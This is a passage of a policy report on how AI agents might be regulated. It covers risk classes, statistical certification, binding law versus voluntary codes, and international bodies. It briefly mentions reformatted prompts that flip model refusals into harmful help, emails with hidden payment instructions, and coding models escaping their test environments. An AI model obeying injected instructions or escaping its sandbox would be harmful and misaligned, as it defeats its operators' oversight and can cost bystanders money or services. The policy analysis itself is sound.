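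A regulator could also use a comparison instead of a number. Britain plans to hold self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and a regulator could similarly require the assistant to make no more payment errors than a careful clerk. The public would find this easier to understand, but someone would first have to measure how often careful clerks make them.

Whatever the standard, a regulator needs tests that can show whether an agent meets it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) doubt that current tests can. They gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions with the same meaning but different wording or formatting. A change as small as switching from lower to upper case could turn a refusal into a helpful answer. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one by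 as much as 20%. The models were fairly small, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

Stanovsky and colleagues compare these tests with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody understands language models well enough to infer from a model's response to one wording how it will respond to another. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore classify AI only by its application. High-risk applications would need human oversight and audits of their results in use, and the others would need clear warnings. If lawmakers counted recruitment as high-risk, the hiring agent could not send rejections on its own. But this proposal relies heavily on people to check the machine's work, and Stanovsky and colleagues themselves call for research into how to stop these people from approving everything.

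### Self-assessment and outdated lists

Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who see providers' self-assessment as the main weakness in the AI Act's enforcement, because a provider saves money by choosing a lower risk class.

How much this matters depends on the agent. The hiring agent's provider has almost no discretion, because it can claim an exemption only under the four conditions in Article 6(3), which the European Commission wants interpreted narrowly. The assistant's provider has much more discretion, because it writes the advertising on which the class depends. It would therefore make sense for authorities to check general assistants first. Having officials classify every system before sale would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also delay thousands of products whose class nobody doubts.

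Lists of uses also go out of date, so EU law requires the Commission to review the high-risk uses in Annex III every year. The Commission can add a use, or change the conditions for an exemption, without a new statute. But under Article 7, a new use must belong to one of the eight areas already on the list. The Commission could add another recruitment tool, but not personal assistants in general just because they had begun to handle large payments.

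Limits on computing power also become outdated. Rules about permissions would probably last longer, because a mistaken €5,000 payment costs the company the same whichever model made it.

### Errors that multiply with use

Risk classes usually apply to a single system, however many people use it. Suppose the assistant sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. In a company where it makes 1,000 payments a day, it makes one error every ten days, which an accountant can probably correct. If it makes a million payments a day across all its customers, it makes 100 errors a day. To get back to one error every ten days, its provider would have to reduce the error rate to one in ten million.

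| Payments a day | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every ten days |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 every ten days |

A million payments may also bring a thousand times the benefit, and human clerks might make even more mistakes, which is a good reason to compare the assistant with clerks before restricting it. But clerks tend to make different mistakes from one another, while copies of one agent can all make the same one. Stanovsky and colleagues warn that AI errors can spread silently through a whole system. If 200 employers use the same hiring agent and it misreads a foreign qualification, an applicant may get 200 rejections. Among 200 human recruiters, at least some would probably read the certificate correctly.

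Existing rules only partly account for scale. The Commission considers the number of users when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and IMDA advises firms to consider how many business processes depend on an agent. California uses the developer's revenue, a rough sign of how widely its models are used. But under all these schemes, the hiring agent stays in the same class whether one employer uses it or 200 do. A regulator could require providers to report how many decisions or payments their agents make, and lower the permitted error rate as the total grows.

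### What a statistical certificate would add

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority decide how often a system may fail and under which conditions it must work. The developer would then have to show by statistical testing that the system stays within that limit.

The example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. The authority sets a maximum failure probability and specifies conditions such as glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The developer takes a random sample of pedestrian images that the system already recognises correctly. For each image, a program called RoMA makes many slightly altered copies and records the system's highest confidence score for a wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a standard formula gives the probability that a random change would cause a mistake.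 A related program, gRoMA, averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. The system gets its certificate if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

This would force the authority to state publicly how many failures it accepts. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test without knowing how the model works inside, and the developer would have to repeat it after every material update. There is also some evidence that the calculation is accurate, since RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on neural networks small enough for a computer to work that answer out. But Levy and Perl use the braking system only to illustrate the procedure, and do not report certifying a real one.

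The certificate depends on three assumptions. The altered copies must be representative, because a random sample can miss a rare but disastrous weakness. The conditions must stay as the authority described them. The scores must also follow a normal distribution, and they often don't when a language model reads text with typing errors. In one such test, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but without a normal distribution the method gives no formal guarantee.

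The number of tests can be an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires at least ln(1/α) / (2t²) test cases, where t is the margin and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. For aviation's limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer that checked a million images a second would need roughly 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very cautious, but their example uses the one-in-a-billion limit without giving the number of images.

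Less ambitious limits are much more practical. For a limit of one error in 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 230 million cases. If the assistant made no errors in testing, a simpler calculation would require only about 46,000 simulated payments, because an agent with an error rate of one in 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of getting them all right. The cases must be independent and resemble the assistant's real payments, but the calculation does not require a normal distribution.

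Even then, the certificate would not cover the assistant's most obvious danger, an email with hidden instructions to pay a criminal, because RoMA measures accidental failures and excludes deliberate attacks. For the hiring agent, the authority would first have to define a wrongful rejection. RoMA also does not test for fairness, and it starts from cases the system already gets right, so an agent that always misreads a certain foreign degree could still pass. The method suits the coding model least, because the main worry is that the model will escape its test environment in a way nobody thought to include in the conditions.

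## The case for binding law and the case for voluntary codes

A regulator who has chosen a risk class and a test for it must still decide whether companies have to comply. The argument for binding law has four premises:

- Agents harm people who never agreed to the risk.
- A company can gain on its competitors by spending less on safety.
- Whoever makes a promise can withdraw it.
- A law can make it expensive to break a rule.

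If all four hold, people an agent might harm should not have to rely on its developer's promises. Defenders of voluntary codes reply that codes are quicker to write and revise than laws, draw on knowledge inside companies, apply across borders and keep bad definitions out of statutes.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Contracts and product warnings do little for those who are not customers. An employer chooses to buy a hiring agent, but rejected applicants have no say in that choice. Similarly, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

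In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer (2023) points out that strict rules also have drawbacks, including products that never get built, higher prices and fewer jobs. The study cites historians who blame regulation for holding back nuclear technology and advanced aviation. These harms also fall on people who never agreed to them. For example, a rule that delays a diagnostic agent by two years harms the patients it would have helped in that time.

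Lack of consent therefore cannot justify requiring official approval for every agent. But Thierer mainly objects to rules that require approval first, and his objection has less force against liability law, which is also binding. Under liability law, a company may launch without permission but must pay for the harm it is responsible for. This works if victims notice the harm, can prove who caused it and can collect the money. A customer will usually notice a missing refund, but a rejected applicant may never learn that an agent misread her degree, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The case for duties before release is strongest for harms that victims may not discover or that companies could not pay for. Thierer also accepts that precautionary rules may be necessary for some uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

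### Why a careful company can lose

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that when one AI company weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even if accidents are expensive.

Two companies are about to launch rival agents, and each expects a profit of €50 million. Safety testing costs €10 million and delays the launch. If only one company tests, the other launches first and takes €20 million of the tester's profit. A company that skips testing expects to lose €15 million to accidents.

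| Company's profit | If its rival tests | If its rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | €40 million | €20 million |
| Company skips testing | €55 million | €35 million |

A company earns €15 million more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and earn €35 million each, although each would have earned €40 million if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty of more than €15 million for skipping would make testing the better choice for each company.

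The example depends on how much of the harm the company has to pay for. If accidents cost it €35 million instead of €15 million, testing would be profitable even without a law. The higher figure may be realistic for a refund agent, because a shop that loses money will look for another supplier. It is less realistic for a hiring agent, because the employer may never notice the good applicants it lost. The premise about competition is therefore much more convincing when the harm falls on outsiders than when it falls on the buyer.

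A national law also changes incentives only for the companies it covers. Thierer argues that countries will not give up AI capabilities while their adversaries develop them. This is a serious objection to limits on development, but it matters less for rules on products, because a country can require foreign companies to comply before they sell there.

### Who can take a promise back

Anthropic needed no one else's consent to withdraw its unconditional promise to pause. But governments also reverse or delay binding rules. Colorado repealed its law on high-risk AI before any company had to comply, and the EU postponed its main high-risk duties by 16 months. In January 2025 a new American president revoked the federal safety requirements his predecessor had created by executive order.

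A company can drop a voluntary promise on its own when the promise becomes inconvenient, but to get a statute repealed it has to persuade legislators, who normally vote in public after opponents have had a chance to object. An executive order gives much weaker protection than a statute because the next president can revoke it alone.

A company can also make its promises harder to withdraw by writing them into contracts. A bank that buys an AI agent could require a yearly outside audit in the contract and sue if the provider cancels the audit. The bank's loan applicants usually could not sue, because they are not parties to the contract.

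### Fines for breaches that nobody notices

A fine deters a company only if the company thinks an authority may catch it. Suppose a safeguard costs €5 million, the fine for omitting it is €20 million and the authority detects one breach in ten. The expected fine is €2 million, so a company that cares only about money will omit the safeguard. To change this, the authority would have to detect more than a quarter of breaches, or lawmakers would have to raise the fine above €50 million.

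Many AI rules do not specify how anyone would detect a breach. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of 19 countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. They found 127 prohibitions, some in laws and others in guidance or bills, and 56% do not indicate who would notice a breach. Absolute bans are the strictest in form, but 27 of the 39 name no means of detection.

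Penalties can make accidents harder to detect, because a company that expects a fine for admitting one has a reason to keep quiet. India's guidelines therefore propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies could report without threat of penalty. A lawmaker could get much of the same benefit by punishing concealment instead of the accident. EU data protection law similarly sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, with fines for missing it. A company may still conceal an accident if it thinks nobody will find out.

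### The defence of soft law

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is among the best-known defenders of soft law. His argument starts from the "pacing problem", which is that technology changes faster than legislators can write rules for it. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, he adapts Churchill's remark about democracy, suggesting that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. To refute him, critics therefore have to show that legislation would do better, not just that voluntary codes are weak.

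Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez led a survey, published in 2021, that collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI. In Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), an interview with both, Gutierrez says that the team looked for programmes regardless of issue, institution or jurisdiction. The programmes date from 2001 to 2019, and about 90% appeared from 2017 to 2019, according to Tech Monitor.

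The survey is good evidence that organisations can write soft law quickly, but the number of programmes does not show whether anyone follows them. Having hundreds of codes may even weaken each one, because a company can choose a code it already meets.

Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, acknowledges that the most cited weakness of soft law is its reliance on aligned incentives, meaning that an organisation will follow a code if it thinks this is in its own interest. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff is more critical. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), he compares 22 sets of guidelines and argues that companies can ignore them without consequences. He also thinks that companies use such guidelines to persuade legislators that binding law is unnecessary. He cites an experiment in which reading a professional code of ethics made no significant difference to software developers'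 decisions.

That experiment tested a general code, and people easily forget general principles when they have work to finish. Singapore's framework contains more practical advice, such as having software refuse an action when no reviewer is available. This safeguard doesn't depend on employees remembering a principle, but the company still has to choose to build it.

Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) edited a special issue on soft law whose articles came from a project funded by the Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours light regulation. The funding does not make their findings wrong, and Gutierrez is open about the weakness of soft law.

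### Speed and bad definitions

Legislation can be slow, but Marchant's argument is stronger against general statutes than against narrow rules. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, whereas Singapore revised its framework for agents in four months. But while that bill was pending, Brazil put three narrower binding instruments into force. One of them, a resolution on AI in the courts, requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours.

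Binding rules can also allow for change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future modifications. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new authorisation. A regulator could similarly approve a refund agent's future model updates in advance, as long as the agent passes the same tests and keeps the same payment limit. Unforeseen changes would still need a new review.

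The worry about definitions is reasonable, because a bad definition in a statute can last for years. Thierer complains that people worried about "AI risk" often fail to define the term precisely enough for regulation. Schwab and colleagues found that only five of 20 binding instruments define general-purpose AI or a similar class, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. Non-binding guidance is a good place to try out a definition, since a mistake there does little damage. But if a binding law leaves the term undefined, companies cannot be sure whether they have to comply.

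South Korea's law sets its training threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions, on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally be in the EU's strictest class but outside Korea's. At least one of these thresholds is probably wrong, and both will become outdated. Korea set its threshold in a decree, which the government can amend without passing a new statute. This solves much of the problem but leaves companies less certain about their future duties.

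### Company knowledge and regulatory capture

A provider knows things about its agent that an official cannot easily discover, such as how often employees overrule it or which tests it has learned to recognise. Companies that help write a code can contribute this knowledge, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient code.

David Sacks objects to Dario Amodei's proposed federal law on the grounds of regulatory capture, an idea with a long history in economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit.

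However, the risk of capture is a poor reason to prefer voluntary codes, because a company that writes its own safety framework already controls the rules. Public involvement in writing the rules reduces the risk of capture but does not remove it. Rost cites critics who say that industry had better access than civil society to the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

The argument is more useful as advice on how to write a law. Lawmakers can exempt small companies from costs that only large ones can absorb, and they can hire public experts so that officials don't depend on what companies tell them. Many governments have started to hire such experts but have given them little power. Schwab and colleagues found AI safety institutes or similar bodies in 11 jurisdictions, and only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models, but companies grant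 access voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time.

### Rules that cross borders

Gutierrez counts soft law's lack of jurisdiction as an advantage, because a code can apply wherever a company works, as the Seoul commitments do.

A law can also change what companies do abroad, but researchers disagree about how much this will happen with AI. Schwab and colleagues describe both positions. Some expect a smaller effect, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write detailed safety documents only for its European customers. Data protection law was different, because companies had to rebuild their systems for Europe and then had little reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. Others expect a larger effect, because the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so customers in other countries would benefit too.

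Both could be right, but about different safeguards. A model trained to refuse to help with cyberattacks will probably refuse everywhere, but a payment limit is part of the software around the model, and a provider can easily switch it off outside Europe. EU rules for models may therefore spread further than EU rules for agents.

Voluntary international cooperation lasts only as long as governments want it to. Britain and the United States declined to sign a statement on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States has also withdrawn from joint testing with other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Rost.

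### What two comparisons from 2026 measure

Schwab and colleagues recorded 382 provisions on general-purpose AI, of which only 22% are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions. They report that half of the 20 jurisdictions they studied have no binding AI instrument of their own, but they name only nine: France and Germany, which rely on EU law, and Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa. The tenth may be the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding rules come from a free zone in Dubai.

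Strict wording is a poor sign of legal force. Schwab and colleagues counted 94 requirements that use words like "must", and most are outside hard law. They also counted 181 recommendations and found that only 32 had an enforcement route.

But guidance can be more effective than its legal status suggests. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told the study's researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", partly because a company that ignores it may lose government contracts. Counting laws therefore understates how much pressure companies face in some countries. The study also does not cover agents separately or measure how many companies comply.

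Rost compares six arrangements by asking the same six questions about each:

- Do the people subject to its decisions get reasons they could accept?
- Can an independent body demand explanations and impose consequences?
- Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system?
- Can the people it affects contest decisions?
- Do decisions happen at the right level of government?
- Would the arrangement survive if one part of it failed?

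| Arrangement | Failing | Strained | Adequate or strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Algorithms for criminal sentencing in the US | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Voluntary commitments by AI companies | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The voluntary commitments get the lowest ratings, partly because the arrangements are rated on whether an outsider can impose consequences, and voluntary schemes have no outside enforcer. The ratings measure who has power over AI companies, not how many accidents each arrangement prevents. Rost gave all the ratings alone and suggests that other researchers repeat the exercise.

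Rost also acknowledges that the voluntary commitments cover the most capable models. The low ratings could therefore be due to weak rules or to the difficulty of overseeing such models. The UK institute's results suggest that weak rules are the cause, because it tests the same kind of model and fails on only one question, but this compares only two cases.

### Designs between law and advice

Lawmakers can set a general duty in statute and let companies show compliance by following a voluntary code, as the EU does for general-purpose models. Experts can then revise the details in the code while the duty stays in force. This arrangement fails if companies that refuse to sign the code get no closer scrutiny, because signing then brings work and few benefits.

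The EU has also limited what its code can do. The AI Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, but the 2026 amendment removed this power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect". A code of this kind is also useless without an underlying duty. For example, the provider of a coding agent outside the high-risk class has no high-risk requirements to show compliance with.

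Another option is guidance from an authority that already supervises a company. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI is not law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Schwab and colleagues found the same kind of pressure in other countries' financial sectors. A supervisor can act quickly through guidance because it already knows the companies and has powers over them.

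Guidance of this kind does not bind companies that the authority does not supervise, which include most AI developers. It may also rely on reporting rules written for older problems. If a bank's agent fails without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction, the bank may not have to report the failure.

A regulator can also escalate its response, an approach that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pictured as a pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). At the base, the regulator relies on advice and persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally to suspending or withdrawing the company's licence. Most cases should end near the base, partly because companies know what comes next.

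Suppose the provider of a hiring agent forgets to document why it claimed an exemption. The authority could first explain the rule and set a deadline, then fine the provider if it does nothing, and take the agent off the market if the documents turn out to be false. This gives an honest provider a chance to correct its mistake and leaves the authority's staff free for difficult cases. The EU's AI Office can escalate similarly with developers of general-purpose models.

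Escalation fails if companies do not believe the regulator will ever use its strongest powers. A small office may hesitate to remove a model on which thousands of businesses depend, and removal from the market has little effect on a model that was never on sale. Escalation also works only if the regulator gets a second chance. If the first time a coding model escapes its test environment it shuts down a hospital network, a warning letter comes too late. A regulator needs to inspect that environment before the test begins.

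### A treaty and a proposed board

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page calls it the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI. A country must ratify the convention, not just sign it, before it is obliged to carry it out. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

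Even then, the convention binds governments rather than companies, so each country has to apply it through its own laws and policies. It deals with AI in general and creates no special duties for the most capable models. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations.

A treaty banning particular AI dangers would have few national laws to build on. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on AI that can carry out cyberattacks. Four jurisdictions address loss of control over AI, but each does so differently, and they have no common threshold.

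It would also be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of radioactive material. Rost points out that tests can show that an AI model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A treaty about reporting incidents would probably be easier to check than one about capabilities, because incidents often leave traces on other people's systems.

Canada has proposed a new international body, the Technology Stability Board. This was a change of direction, as its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had earlier said that Canada would not regulate alone if the United States and China were not interested, paNOW reports. On 22 September 2026, Solomon discussed an AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija (2026), *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The board still did not exist on 3 December, when Solomon said that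 something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

The new board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial rules through soft law, making recommendations that its members decide how to apply at home. If the new board worked the same way, it could not fine a company or stop a training run. Thierer opposes a global AI regulator as unwise and unlikely to work, but recommends constant communication between countries. A board with these limited powers would come close to that recommendation.

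Such a board could still combine and compare incident reports from different companies, even without any power to punish. Schwab and colleagues found no body with that job in their 20 jurisdictions. If agents from three developers escaped their test environments through the same flaw, each developer might report only its own case, and nobody would see the pattern. But the board would need the reports, and outside the EU the researchers found no binding duty on AI providers to report serious incidents. They did not examine American law, however, and California requires such reports from developers of the most capable models.

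The United States' position is the main obstacle, because many of the leading developers are American. During the UN General Assembly in September, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the November elections, hoping a weakened President Trump would make agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects talks to take time even with a new Congress.
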